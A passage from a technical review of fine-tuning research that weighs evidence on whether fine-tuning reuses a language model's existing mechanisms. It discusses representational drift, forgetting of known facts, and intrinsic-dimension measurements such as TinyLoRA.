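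Luo and colleagues conclude that a persistent gradient suppresses the behaviour, and that accumulated noise later erodes the representations, a process they call representational drift. The weights' distance from their starting values also grew as $\sqrt{t}$ late in training, as the noise explanation predicts.

If two runs have the same product $S = \eta t$, the persistent push moves the weights equally far in both. The noise moves them by

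$$\eta\sqrt{t} = \sqrt{\eta\cdot\eta t} = \sqrt{\eta S}.$$

Reducing the learning rate tenfold and taking ten times as many steps therefore reduces drift by a factor of $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$. If the number of steps stayed the same, the drift would be ten times smaller, but so would the useful movement, and the model might not learn the task.

The following schedule is a hypothetical example. In it, behaviour changes once a persistent push has moved the weights by 0.05, and the model loses the representations once noise has moved the weights by 0.05. Every run has $\eta t = 10$.

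| Learning rate | Steps until behaviour changes | Steps until representations go | Steps in the run | Noise movement at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 50 | 2,500 | 10,000 | 0.100 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 500 | 250,000 | 100,000 | 0.032 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 5,000 | 25,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.010 |

All three runs change the behaviour, but only the one with the highest learning rate loses the representations. In actual training, weights have different thresholds and even a persistent gradient shrinks as the model learns, so only the scaling applies.

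An experiment by Luo and colleagues supports the noise explanation over the alternative that the loss eventually destroys the representations of deleted rules by pushing against the rules after the model has stopped using them. They removed a token from the loss once its score was far below that of the most likely token, which stopped the push against deleted rules. The rules' rate then settled at a small value, but their representations declined along the same curve as before.

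The main limitation is that Luo and colleagues fine-tuned at $10^{-4}$, the pretraining rate, whereas fine-tuning usually uses a much lower learning rate. If their laws hold at a rate 100 times lower, behaviour would change 100 times later and representations would be lost 10,000 times later, so most runs would end long before the drift mattered. But they tested only a tenfold range of rates. Their base model was also pretrained at a constant rate, and Rofin and colleagues' results suggest that a model whose rate fell during pretraining would be easier to disturb.

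### Weight decay and a pull towards the starting weights

Many training recipes include weight decay, which multiplies every weight by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the decay coefficient. After $t$ steps, decay alone would have multiplied the weights by about $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$, so it takes about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps to shrink them substantially. With $\eta = 10^{-4}$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, that is 100,000 steps.

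In the grammar model, weight decay did not affect how fast the deleted rules disappeared from the output. When the decay time, $1/(\eta\lambda)$, was shorter than the drift time, the representations disappeared after about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, so a larger $\lambda$ removed them sooner. When the decay time was longer, drift removed them first and decay made little difference. The two formulas imply that decay matters more at low learning rates, since the drift time grows as $1/\eta^2$ and the decay time only as $1/\eta$. In the illustrative schedule, with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and a decay coefficient of 0.1, decay would act after a million steps, 25 times sooner than noise.

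Luo and colleagues also tried pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values, changing each weight by $\eta\lambda(\theta_0-\theta)$ per step. The model still stopped using the deleted rules, so a small movement of the weights is enough to suppress them. A weak pull delayed the loss of the representations, and a stronger one prevented it for the whole run. In the random-walk picture, the pull limits the spread of the noise to a typical distance of about $\sqrt{\eta/2\lambda}$. With the same example values this is 0.022, below the threshold assumed in the schedule.

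Prashant and colleagues' results with larger models are less dramatic. Penalizing distance from the starting weights cut the general loss by 44% in Qwen and 29% in Llama, and barely reduced learning. Their models also had to learn new facts, so some of the forgetting may have come from continued training on those facts, in which case a penalty strong enough to prevent it would also have prevented the model from learning them.

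### What relearning measures

The grammar experiment is also a reason to be cautious about using retraining to test whether a capability survives. Luo and colleagues took checkpoints from different points in fine-tuning and retrained them on the full grammar. When the checkpoint came after the behaviour had changed but before the representations had, the model relearned the rules of the upper three levels faster than a new network learned them. The last checkpoint kept this advantage only at the top level.

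Relearning became slower well before the probes showed any damage. As fine-tuning continued, the model gave deleted rules lower and lower probabilities, and retraining had to undo this first. The model always relearned the bottom level more slowly than a new network learned it, even while its representations were intact. Slow relearning can therefore mean that the model strongly suppresses a mechanism it still has. These measurements come from a single run.

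### How lazy the early phase is

Intact representations might suggest that the early phase of fine-tuning is lazy, but the linearised model reproduces only part of it. The time until the model stopped using a deleted rule grew with the level $\ell$ of the rule and the number $m_{\text{keep}}$ of rules kept per symbol, as

$$t_\ell \propto m_{\text{keep}}^{\ell/2}.$$

With three rules kept, suppression at the top of the four levels should take $3^{3/2}\approx5.2$ times as long as at the bottom.

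Luo and colleagues explain this by the size of the first gradient step, which is proportional to how much fine-tuning changes the probability of the next token. At the bottom level, deleting three of six rules raises the probability of a kept continuation from about $1/6$ to $1/3$ and lowers that of a deleted one from $1/6$ to zero. Higher rules affect the next token through more paths, whose effects average out, so the change shrinks by a factor of about $\sqrt{m_{\text{keep}}}$ per level. The law follows if the time is inversely proportional to the size of this step.

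This reasoning assumes that the model behaves like a linear readout of fixed features and that its first step is typical of later ones. Both assumptions hold at the bottom level, where the linearised transformer began to drop the deleted rules at the same time as the real one. At higher levels the linearised transformer took longer, so the real network was adjusting its features even while probing showed that it still treated the deleted rules as synonyms. Luo and colleagues do not explain why the law still holds at those levels.

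### Two languages, code and new rules

Luo and colleagues tested whether the gap between behaviour and representation also occurs in natural language. They trained a model with 34 million parameters on documents that mixed English and French sentences, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before step 100. To measure representations, they compared its activations for French sentences with those for the same sentences with their words shuffled. The activations became more alike after about 100 steps, which suggests that the model was losing its ability to represent the meaning of French sentences. When retrained on both languages from step 100, the model recovered its French almost immediately, but when retrained from step 1,000 or later, it needed nearly as much training as a model that had only ever seen English. Results were similar for fine-tuning on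 French alone and for models of English and Turkish, which differ much more in grammar.

The events occur in the same order as in the grammar, but the cause may differ. The interval between the two changes was much shorter. Luo and colleagues also did not vary the learning rate in these models, so the $1/\eta$ and $1/\eta^2$ laws are untested there. At 100 steps, a persistent gradient that repurposes French features for English is at least as plausible a cause as accumulated noise.

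They also fine-tuned the 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open code model, for 30,000 steps. They trained on Python files they had rewritten to follow a single convention for either indentation or string formatting. They report a similar separation only "in limited cases".

All these experiments narrow the data to part of what the model already knew. Luo and colleagues also gave the model something new to learn by changing the rules at only one level of the grammar. Its predictions first got worse, until it seemed to know only the levels below the new rules. It then relearned the changed level and those above it, one after another, much more slowly than it had made the initial adjustment. New rules at the bottom reduced it nearly to guessing and took the longest to learn, because it could not use the three unchanged levels above until it had relearned the bottom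 one. The probes measured only how well the model adapted to the new grammar, so they don't show whether its representations of the old rules survived.

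## How much fine-tuning data there is and what it contains

The length of a fine-tuning run usually depends on the size of the dataset. If there are $N$ examples, the model goes through all of them $E$ times, and each step uses a batch of $B$ examples, then the number of steps is

$$t = \frac{NE}{B}.$$

This formula does not include how much the examples differ from one another. A hundred thousand sentences built from a few templates may vary less than a thousand pages of ordinary text.

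The table shows three hypothetical runs with the same learning rate and a batch size of 10. The last two columns show how far the weights move relative to the first run. As before, this movement grows as $t$ for a persistent push and as $\sqrt{t}$ for noise.

| Different examples | Passes | Steps | Movement from a persistent push | Movement from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 300 | 1 | 1 |
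| 100,000 | 3 | 30,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 30,000 | 100 | 10 |

Three passes over 100,000 examples take a hundred times as many training steps as three passes over 1,000 examples at the same batch size. If the larger dataset changes the model's circuits more, the cause could be the extra examples or the extra steps, so this comparison alone can't show that large datasets reorganise a model. Giving the small dataset 300 passes makes the steps equal, but the model may then memorise the 1,000 examples. Making the large dataset's batches a hundred times larger equalises both steps and passes, but each update is then less noisy.

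### A hundred passes over one dataset

In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) kept the dataset fixed and varied the number of passes over it. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on the name task (indirect object identification), using 6,360 sentences such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to Rebecca". The sentences were built from 15 templates, 100 names and 20 common words. With a batch size of 10, one pass took 636 steps.

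They measured performance by the logit difference, the model's raw score for the correct name minus its score for the repeated one. Before fine-tuning it was 3.55, so the model already gave the correct name about 35 times the probability of the repeated one. After various numbers of passes, they searched for the circuit again and ran the original circuit in the fine-tuned model. The difference between the two circuits' scores is the contribution of the newly added components.

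| Passes | Steps | Whole model | New circuit alone | Contribution of added components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 636 | 6.32 | 6.22 | 1.20 (19%) |
| 3 | 1,908 | 11.56 | 11.50 | 2.20 (19%) |
| 10 | 6,360 | 15.51 | 15.26 | 1.48 (10%) |
| 25 | 15,900 | 19.47 | 19.45 | 0.37 (2%) |
| 100 | 63,600 | 26.83 | 26.65 | 0.41 (2%) |

The original components accounted for more of the performance as training went on, which is strong evidence of reuse. The heads that copy the correct name attended less to the repeated name and wrote the correct one more strongly. One head that had been only a backup became an ordinary copying head, and the other added heads also performed the same functions as existing heads. The heads that lower the score of the correct name also grew stronger, although they work against the task.

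Fine-tuning for 63,600 steps did not reorganise this circuit, at least at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and on data that rewarded what the circuit already did. The experiment does not show whether a larger or more varied dataset would have reorganised it.

### Wrong answers in the same sentences

Chhabra and colleagues also made corrupted datasets to vary the content while keeping the number of examples and the steps per pass the same. In one, each sentence ended with a random name that had not appeared earlier in it. After three passes on this data, the model still ranked the correct name first on a sample sentence, but by only 0.3 over the next name, which was not in the prompt. The copying heads had stopped copying the correct name. The heads that normally steer them away from the repeated name now steered them away from the correct name as well.

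In another dataset, the last word was the repeated name, as in "Mark gave flowers to Mark". Five passes over this data changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −11.06. The copying heads promoted the repeated name, and the heads that had lowered the correct name's logit lowered the repeated name's instead. Counting shared heads would suggest reuse here, although several of those heads had reversed their function. A third dataset, which replaced the second mention of the repeated name with a new name, had no significant effect on the mechanism.

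Retraining on the correct sentences reversed the damage, taking three passes for the model trained on random names and five for the one trained on repeated names. The circuits found afterwards had faithfulness of 95% and 96%, and heads had returned to their original roles, often more strongly than before. Chhabra and colleagues had no control model that lacked the circuit from the start, so the speed of recovery is weak evidence that part of the old mechanism survived. The return of particular heads to their original roles is better evidence, since there would be no reason for a model relearning the task from scratch to use the same heads.

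GPT-2 Small showed a similar pattern when it had to complete "The war lasted from the year 17XX to the year 17" with a later year. The score was the probability of later years minus that of earlier ones. It was 95% after three passes of fine-tuning on correct data and −97% after three passes on data with earlier years as the answers. In the model trained on earlier years, most attention heads had dropped out of the circuit and a late MLP block favoured earlier years. Three more passes over correct data restored the heads and the block's original function, and raised the score to 94%.

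### Facts the model does not know

The corrupted sentences contradicted something the model could already do. Fine-tuning data can also contain facts that are true but new to the model. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied these in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* by varying the content of a dataset while keeping its size fixed. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and questions about entities in Wikidata, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation.

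For each fact, they gave the base model ten prompts with different worked examples, and took its most likely answer and 16 random samples each time. If the most likely answer was always right, the fact was "highly known". If it was sometimes right, the fact was "maybe known", and if only a random sample was ever right, "weakly known". A fact was "unknown" if the model never produced the answer. They then fine-tuned on facts from one category at a time, either stopping when accuracy on a development set peaked, which took 5 to 10 passes, or continuing to 50. The table gives accuracy in percent on test questions whose facts were not in the training data:

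| Fine-tuning facts | All questions, early stop | All questions, 50 passes | Highly known facts, early stop | Highly known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

The datasets were equally large, so 50 passes took the same number of steps in every row. The number of steps can't explain why accuracy on highly known facts stayed at 98.4% in one case and fell to 55.8% in another. Fine-tuning on facts the model recalled unreliably gave the best overall result, apparently because it taught the model to use knowledge it already had.

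The damage from unknown facts came late because the model learned them much more slowly than known ones. In mixed datasets, accuracy followed a simple formula that explained 86% of its variation:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u,$$

where $k$ is the number of known examples that the model has learned to answer, divided by the size of the dataset, and $u$ is the same for unknown examples. In a dataset that is half known and half unknown, learning only the known half gives 40.6%, and learning the rest brings this down to 36.4%. The observed fall was of the same size, from 43.0% at the early stop to 38.8% after 50 passes.

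Gekhman and colleagues also removed the unknown facts from the mixed datasets, which prevented most of the late damage. But the smaller datasets also meant fewer steps over 50 passes, so the comparison by category is cleaner. In another test, they kept the unknown questions but changed the answers to "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer was then 61.8% at both points, so the harm seems to come from the new answers rather than the unfamiliar questions.

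These results come from one model and measure only its answers, so they don't show whether the old facts were gone or just harder to retrieve.

### New facts that resemble old ones

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside the model in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They repeated the mixed-dataset experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B and tested the model on facts it already knew that were not in the fine-tuning data. Accuracy on these facts peaked at 93% within two passes through the data, while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the unknown facts.

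Training only the attention layers taught the model the format but just 1% of the unknown facts, and accuracy on the held-out facts stayed at 93.1%. Training only the MLP blocks taught it 94.1% of the unknown facts, but accuracy on the held-out facts ended at 78.2%, about the same as when the whole model was trained. The model therefore appears able to adapt to the task through attention without changing its stored facts.

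To find out which new facts do the damage, they invented places and assigned them to real countries. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee", and two intermediate kinds replaced one or two pieces of a name with pieces of an identifier. The table shows how close each kind was to real cities in the base model's last layer, and how far accuracy on known facts fell after training on 10,000 of them:

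| Kind of place name | Mean cosine similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The model learned the new facts completely with either kind of name, so the difference comes from how much those facts resemble what it already stored. Its representations of held-out entities in a middle layer drifted by about 5% in cosine during the first pass. Training on identifiers caused no further drift, but training on name-like places raised the total to about 11%.

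Kaplan and colleagues varied the number of new facts from a thousand to a million. At a million, training on name-like places lowered accuracy by 39 points, while training on identifiers lowered it by 0 to 4 points at every scale. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that a large dataset reorganises a model, but dataset size may be confounded with the number of training steps. The researchers kept the optimisation identical across scales. If that includes the number of passes, the largest dataset took a thousand times as many steps as the smallest. Comparing the two kinds of name at the same scale avoids this problem, and suggests that many steps alone are not enough to cause forgetting, since the model took as many on identifiers.

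They explain the pattern by treating the model's memory as a table of keys (representations of the places) and answers. Learning a new fact with key $k_j$ disturbs a stored fact with key $k_h$ in proportion to their overlap, $\rho_{jh} = k_j \cdot k_h$. The disturbances point in different directions and partly cancel, so after $M$ new facts their typical size is proportional to

$$\sqrt{M\,\overline{\rho_h^2}},$$

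where $\overline{\rho_h^2}$ is the average squared overlap. The model forgets the stored fact when the disturbance exceeds the margin by which the right answer led. A hundred times as many facts therefore cause a disturbance ten times as large.

The theory explains why both overlap and scale matter, but it doesn't fit all the numbers. A million identifiers caused less forgetting than ten thousand name-like places, although the theory predicts that they should disturb a stored fact about six times as much if the cosines in the table are the overlaps. The cosines may overstate the overlap that matters, for example if all inputs share a common component in the last layer. The researchers call their account qualitative and claim only that it predicts which conditions cause more forgetting, but here it predicts the wrong order unless the overlap is measured differently.

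After fine-tuning on 15,000 ordinary instruction-following examples, accuracy on known facts was 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below the base model's. The loss is therefore probably smaller when the data isn't built to contain new facts.

### Old circuits with overwritten contents

*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) found much faster damage in a small transformer pretrained on invented biographies. When fine-tuned only on new people, the model lost much of its knowledge of the old ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The loss was worse with more new people. Fine-tuning on a subset of the old people caused no such damage.

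The model's attention patterns hardly changed during this collapse, and the same collapse occurred in a network with one hidden layer and no attention. So the circuit for looking up a person probably survived, while the facts stored in the MLP blocks did not. Mixing old biographies into the fine-tuning data helped the model recover but did not prevent the initial drop. The known facts in Gekhman and colleagues' mixtures are therefore unlikely to be the only reason the damage came later in their experiments.

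### Facts that pretraining stored badly

Some facts are in the pretraining data and the model can recite them, yet fine-tuning can't teach it to use them. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, pretrained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each covering six attributes such as birth date and employer. They fine-tuned the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. What mattered was how varied the biographies had been:

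| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Correct answers about the other half (%) |
|---|---|
| One, with sentences in a fixed order | 9.7 |
| Five wordings, in a fixed order | 41 |
| One wording, in five shuffled orders | 70 |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6 |

With a single biography per person, the model predicted the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy when given the preceding text, but it answered only 9.7% of questions correctly. Most of those correct answers were birth dates, which always came right after the name in the biography. Making the model more than five times larger and pretraining it for 1,350 passes did not solve the problem, so repeating the same biographies did not make up for the lack of varied ones.

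Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find where in the text the model could identify each attribute. With one biography per person, a probe placed right after the name predicted the employer with about 2% accuracy, and probing succeeded only at the word just before the employer. The model had tied the employer to the earlier sentences instead of to the person. With five varied biographies per person, the probe right after the name was almost perfect. The model trained on single biographies had no link from name to employer for fine-tuning to reuse, so fine-tuning could only teach it the answers for the people in the fine-tuning data.

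The timing of the questions also mattered. When the researchers added the same kind of questions about half of the people to the pretraining data, alongside the single biographies, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half.

### A sudden change that variety delays

Zucchet and colleagues found an abrupt transition during pretraining. Their model first learned how common each attribute value was, then stopped improving for a long time, and finally began to learn facts about individuals. The attention circuit for recalling these facts formed during this plateau. When they gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had already passed it, the plateau disappeared.

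The plateau lasted almost in proportion to the number of people in the data, so adding people at a fixed number of steps delayed the new circuit. This is the opposite of what one would expect if a larger dataset itself triggered reorganisation. In runs with a fixed budget of 16,000 steps, the model left the plateau sooner when some people appeared much more often than others, though too much imbalance also slowed it down. These results may not carry over to fine-tuning, which usually starts from a model whose circuits already exist. In the same study's fine-tuning runs, attention patterns stayed stable, with no sign of a second transition.

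## Intrinsic dimension: how small an update is enough

Fine-tuning usually adjusts every weight in a model, but it may not need to adjust them all independently. Some models do nearly as well as with full fine-tuning when given only a few hundred trainable parameters, and in one case thirteen. Some researchers conclude that these models already had the ability and that fine-tuning only brought it out. If so, measuring the smallest sufficient update would be an easy way to test for reuse.

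### Training in a random slice of the weights

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, proposed the measure. Let $\theta$ be the list of a network's $D$ weights and $\theta_0$ their starting values. Instead of training $\theta$ directly, one trains a much shorter list $z$ of $d$ numbers, all starting at zero, and sets

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz,$$

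where $P$ is a $D \times d$ matrix of random numbers that stays fixed throughout. Every weight can still change, but the weights can only move together, in $d$ independent directions. The intrinsic dimension, $d_{90}$, is the smallest $d$ at which the network reaches 90% of the performance of ordinary training. Li and colleagues chose 90% because the dimension needed to match ordinary training exactly varied widely and was sometimes nearly as large as $D$.

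In their toy example, 1,000 numbers fall into ten groups, and the numbers in each group must add up to a given total. These ten conditions give an intrinsic dimension of 10, and training in random subspaces first succeeded at $d = 10$. A network with 199,210 weights needed 750 dimensions to recognise handwritten digits, and a small one needed 4 to balance a pendulum. When they shuffled the digit labels, a network needed 190,000 dimensions to memorise the 50,000 arbitrary answers.

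*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) notes that the measured value also varies with the chosen tolerance and the optimiser, so it is not the true intrinsic dimension.

### BERT and RoBERTa in 2020

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, took $\theta_0$ to be the weights of a pretrained language model. Their two main tasks were detecting paraphrases in MRPC, which has about 3,700 sentence pairs, and detecting questions with the same meaning in QQP, which has about 363,000 question pairs. For RoBERTa-Large, which has roughly 355 million weights, storing $P$ at $d = 1{,}000$ would take 1.42 terabytes, so they used a fast transform that multiplies by a random matrix without storing it. They trained each model at 100 values of $d$ between 10 and 10,000. In a second version,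 they used some of the $d$ numbers to scale each layer separately, so that training could concentrate on the layers that mattered most.

| Model | MRPC, plain | MRPC, layer scales | QQP, plain | QQP, layer scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,861 | 1,608 | 9,295 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 2,493 | 1,037 | 1,389 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 1,000 | 896 | 1,389 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 322 | 207 | 774 | 774 |

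They also pretrained a RoBERTa-Base from scratch and measured $d_{90}$ on six tasks after every 10,000 steps. $d_{90}$ fell steadily, although pretraining never involved those tasks, and it was always lower for easy tasks than for hard ones. Among published models, those with more parameters had lower dimensions on MRPC. These models also differed in their training recipes, and the larger ones were probably more competent to begin with. In the networks Li and colleagues trained from scratch, by contrast, a 24-fold difference in size changed the dimension by a factor of only 1.33.

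Aghajanyan and colleagues used the low dimension to explain why a model with hundreds of millions of weights doesn't simply overfit a few thousand examples. If each of the $d$ numbers can take $r$ values, training can only produce one of $r^d$ models. Any one of them, fixed in advance, has a probability of at most $e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$ of looking better on $m$ training examples than on new ones by more than $\varepsilon$. Adding up these probabilities over all $r^d$ models gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

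$$\text{test error} - \text{training error} \le \sqrt{\frac{d\ln r + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}},$$

which grows as $\sqrt{d/m}$ and does not depend on $D$. With 32-bit numbers, the limit for RoBERTa-Large is about 0.15 on QQP but 0.79 on MRPC, which is useless, since always giving the commoner answer on MRPC is wrong only about a third of the time. The bound also holds only for models trained inside the subspace. Aghajanyan and colleagues say that nobody had proved that ordinary fine-tuning stays in such a space. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning, with an adapter that can shrink to a single trainable number.

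### Small updates extracted from large ones

Two later papers started from ordinary fine-tuning and looked for a small part of the update that would do the same work. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-Base and then kept the new values of only a few weights, resetting the rest:

$$\bar\theta = \gamma \odot \theta_{\text{ft}} + (1-\gamma)\odot\theta_{0}.$$

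Here $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ holds the fine-tuned weights, and the mask $\gamma$ is 1 for the weights to keep and 0 for the others. They searched for the mask that performed best on the task. With 4,096 training examples, keeping fewer than 8,500 weights, or 0.01% of the model, recovered at least 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy on every task. Keeping the weights that had moved furthest worked much worse than keeping the ones the search found.

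The result depends on the training method. Models fine-tuned on one task with the optimiser AdamW had no such small set of weights unless the researchers added a penalty on weight changes. Training only the model's bias terms, the constants added inside each layer, works about as well as full fine-tuning. But when the same researchers copied just the biases from an ordinarily fine-tuned model into the base model, the skill didn't transfer. Full fine-tuning and bias-only training therefore reach similar accuracy through different changes, so the fact that a small update is enough doesn't show what a full update did.

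Zhang, Liu and Shao (2023), in *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces*, replaced the random matrix $P$ with directions taken from the task. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa normally, saved the weights after each epoch, and extracted the main directions in which each layer's weights had moved. Then, starting again from the base model, they trained 32 numbers per layer along those directions (64 for the largest task). BERT averaged 81.2 over eight tasks, compared with 82.1 for full fine-tuning and 72.5 for the same number of random directions. The input embeddings and the final classification layer were trained without this restriction in all these runs, so the total number of trainable parameters was far higher.

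Zhang and colleagues also found unusually large updates in about 0.3% of the weights in the encoder (the model's main stack of layers). Setting these weights to zero reduced BERT's performance to chance on several tasks, and the researchers infer that the weights carry task-specific knowledge. But many of the weights belong to normalisation layers that every task uses, so zeroing them instead of restoring their pretrained values may simply have broken the model.

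### Thirteen numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much smaller. Their adapter, TinyLoRA, breaks each weight matrix into its strongest output directions $U$, their strengths $\Sigma$ and the matching input directions $V$, and builds the update from a small square matrix $R$:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + U\Sigma R V^\top, \qquad R = v_1P_1 + \dots + v_uP_u.$$

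The $P_i$ are small, fixed random matrices, so training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$, which many layers can share. The update can only remix directions that the pretrained weight matrix already uses strongly, so it is less arbitrary than an update in a random subspace of all the weights.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, after reinforcement learning that trained only 13 parameters (26 bytes). Supervised fine-tuning with the same number of parameters reached 83%. The paper's text gives the model's score before this training as 76%, but its results table lists 88.2% for that model and 76.0% for the smaller 3-billion-parameter model. If the table is right, the gain from reinforcement learning was about 3 points, not 15. Across six mathematics tests, training 13 parameters gave about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training 196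 gave 87%.

Other models respond much less. In *How Low Can You Go* (2026), TinyLoRA with up to four numbers per vector changed the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B by at most 1.9 points, while an ordinary LoRA of rank 32 added about 19 points on GSM8K. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining, which would fit the idea that a small update works when the model already has the ability. But the random matrices may also have missed the useful directions in the other models.

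Steering vectors, trained vectors added to the residual stream at each layer, are larger but still tiny updates. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that they recover the mathematical performance of models fully trained with reinforcement learning, and concludes that such training amplifies latent skills. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) finds that a vector at a single layer generally helps but does not match vectors at all layers when the model samples its answers.

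These numbers are not comparable with those from 2020. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026), for example, measures dimension by the size of the LoRA adapter a task needs, because random projections of all the weights are hard to train in large models.

### From a small update to an old mechanism

The argument for reuse is that a few parameters are enough for fine-tuning to succeed, so the update carries little information. On this argument, the capability must already have been in the base model, and so fine-tuning reuses the model's existing mechanism.

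Whether a few parameters are enough depends on the threshold, which is a share of full performance and not of the improvement. The table uses Zhang and colleagues' accuracies for BERT, in percent:

| Task | Full fine-tuning | 90% threshold | Encoder frozen | Random directions | Task's own directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 92.0 | 82.8 | 88.8 | 89.5 | 89.9 |
| Same question? (QQP) | 91.1 | 82.0 | 84.5 | 85.9 | 89.7 |
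| Does the sentence answer the question? (QNLI) | 90.8 | 81.7 | 81.6 | 83.4 | 87.7 |
| Does one sentence follow from the other? (MNLI) | 83.4 | 75.1 | 71.6 | 72.9 | 81.2 |
| Paraphrase? (MRPC) | 84.5 | 76.0 | 69.7 | 70.8 | 84.3 |

On SST-2 and QQP, the model passes the threshold without any change to its encoder. On MRPC, always giving the more common answer scores 68.4%, so a model at the threshold has made slightly less than half of the possible improvement over that score. By the same rule, the intrinsic dimension of GSM8K for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct would be zero, since in the table the model scores 88.2% before fine-tuning, which is more than 90% of the 91.7% it scores after full fine-tuning.

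With a random projection, the update carries little information. The 207 numbers for MRPC take up less than a kilobyte, and anyone can regenerate $P$ from a random seed. This isn't true when researchers use the task to choose the directions or weights. Specifying which 8,500 of 85 million weights to change takes about 125,000 bits, before storing any of their values. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a subspace built from eight tasks, with one direction for each, gave BERT an average score of 82.5. Leaving out the direction from the task being tested lowered this to 76.5, so the directions held information about the task.

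A small amount of information can also make a large change. The 207 numbers change all 355 million weights of RoBERTa-Large, and intrinsic dimension does not limit the size of that change. It counts the directions available for training, so it does not measure how much of the model ends up working differently.

For easy tasks, a low intrinsic dimension is doubtful evidence that the capability was already there, because it may mean only that the task is easy to specify. The pendulum network started from random weights and had no capability to bring out, yet it could be trained by adjusting only four numbers. In *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026), networks trained from scratch to satisfy a physical equation matched the loss of full training in a random ten-dimensional subspace.

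The inference is stronger when the task clearly needs more information than the update holds. A 26-byte update could not contain both English and arithmetic, so Qwen must have had them already, though its score before fine-tuning shows that more directly. The decline in intrinsic dimension during pretraining is better evidence than any single low figure, because the task and the architecture stay the same. But pretraining may have supplied only general features, such as word meanings, which fine-tuning assembled into a short new computation. *Neural Thickets* (2026) offers another explanation, that weights which solve a variety of tasks are plentiful near the pretrained ones, so even a random subspace is likely to reach some of them. That would explain why small updates work, but not which mechanism they end up using.

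Even if the capability was present, its mechanism may not be the one that used to produce the behaviour. Suppose a base model contains two computations, $f$ and $g$, and its output is

$$y = (1-s)\,g(x) + s\,f(x).$$

Changing the single number $s$ from 0 to 1 replaces $g$ with $f$. This one-dimensional update entirely changes the computation behind the behaviour, although $f$ already existed. A wrapper can be just as small. In Jain and colleagues' compiled counting model, deleting one weight from the fine-tuned version brought back much of the old skill.

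*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) combines a small update with separate evidence that the base model already had the ability. It compares three base models with four versions of them trained by reinforcement learning, checking which token each would choose next in the same text. The choices differed at only 1 to 4% of positions, and there the trained model's choice was nearly always among the base model's five most likely tokens. A LoRA with 0.27 to 0.49% as many parameters as the model, trained on 100 problems to imitate the reinforcement-trained version, matched its accuracy. For a 7-billion-parameter model, that is still about 20 million parameters or more. The paper also finds that the base model matches the trained one exactly if it is given the trained model's tokens wherever their choices differ. This means little, because with deterministic decoding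 the base model then just reproduces the trained model's text. The rarity of the differences suggests that training mostly reweighted existing options, but the tokens do not show which circuits produced them.

### A measurement that would count

A low intrinsic dimension would be evidence of reuse if fine-tuning that builds a new mechanism usually needed a higher dimension. For example, if the dimension were low in 90% of reuse cases and 60% of new-mechanism cases, finding a low dimension would multiply the odds of reuse by only 1.5. Nobody knows the real percentages, and a literature search found no measurement of intrinsic dimension on a task known to need a new circuit.

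Jain and colleagues' two compiled models would suit such a test, since the sorting model can reuse its sorting to return a letter of a different rank, while the counting model needs new attention to count b's properly. Researchers could measure the dimension for both tasks, replacing the usual threshold with a share of the improvement,

$$\frac{A_d - A_0}{A_{\text{full}} - A_0},$$

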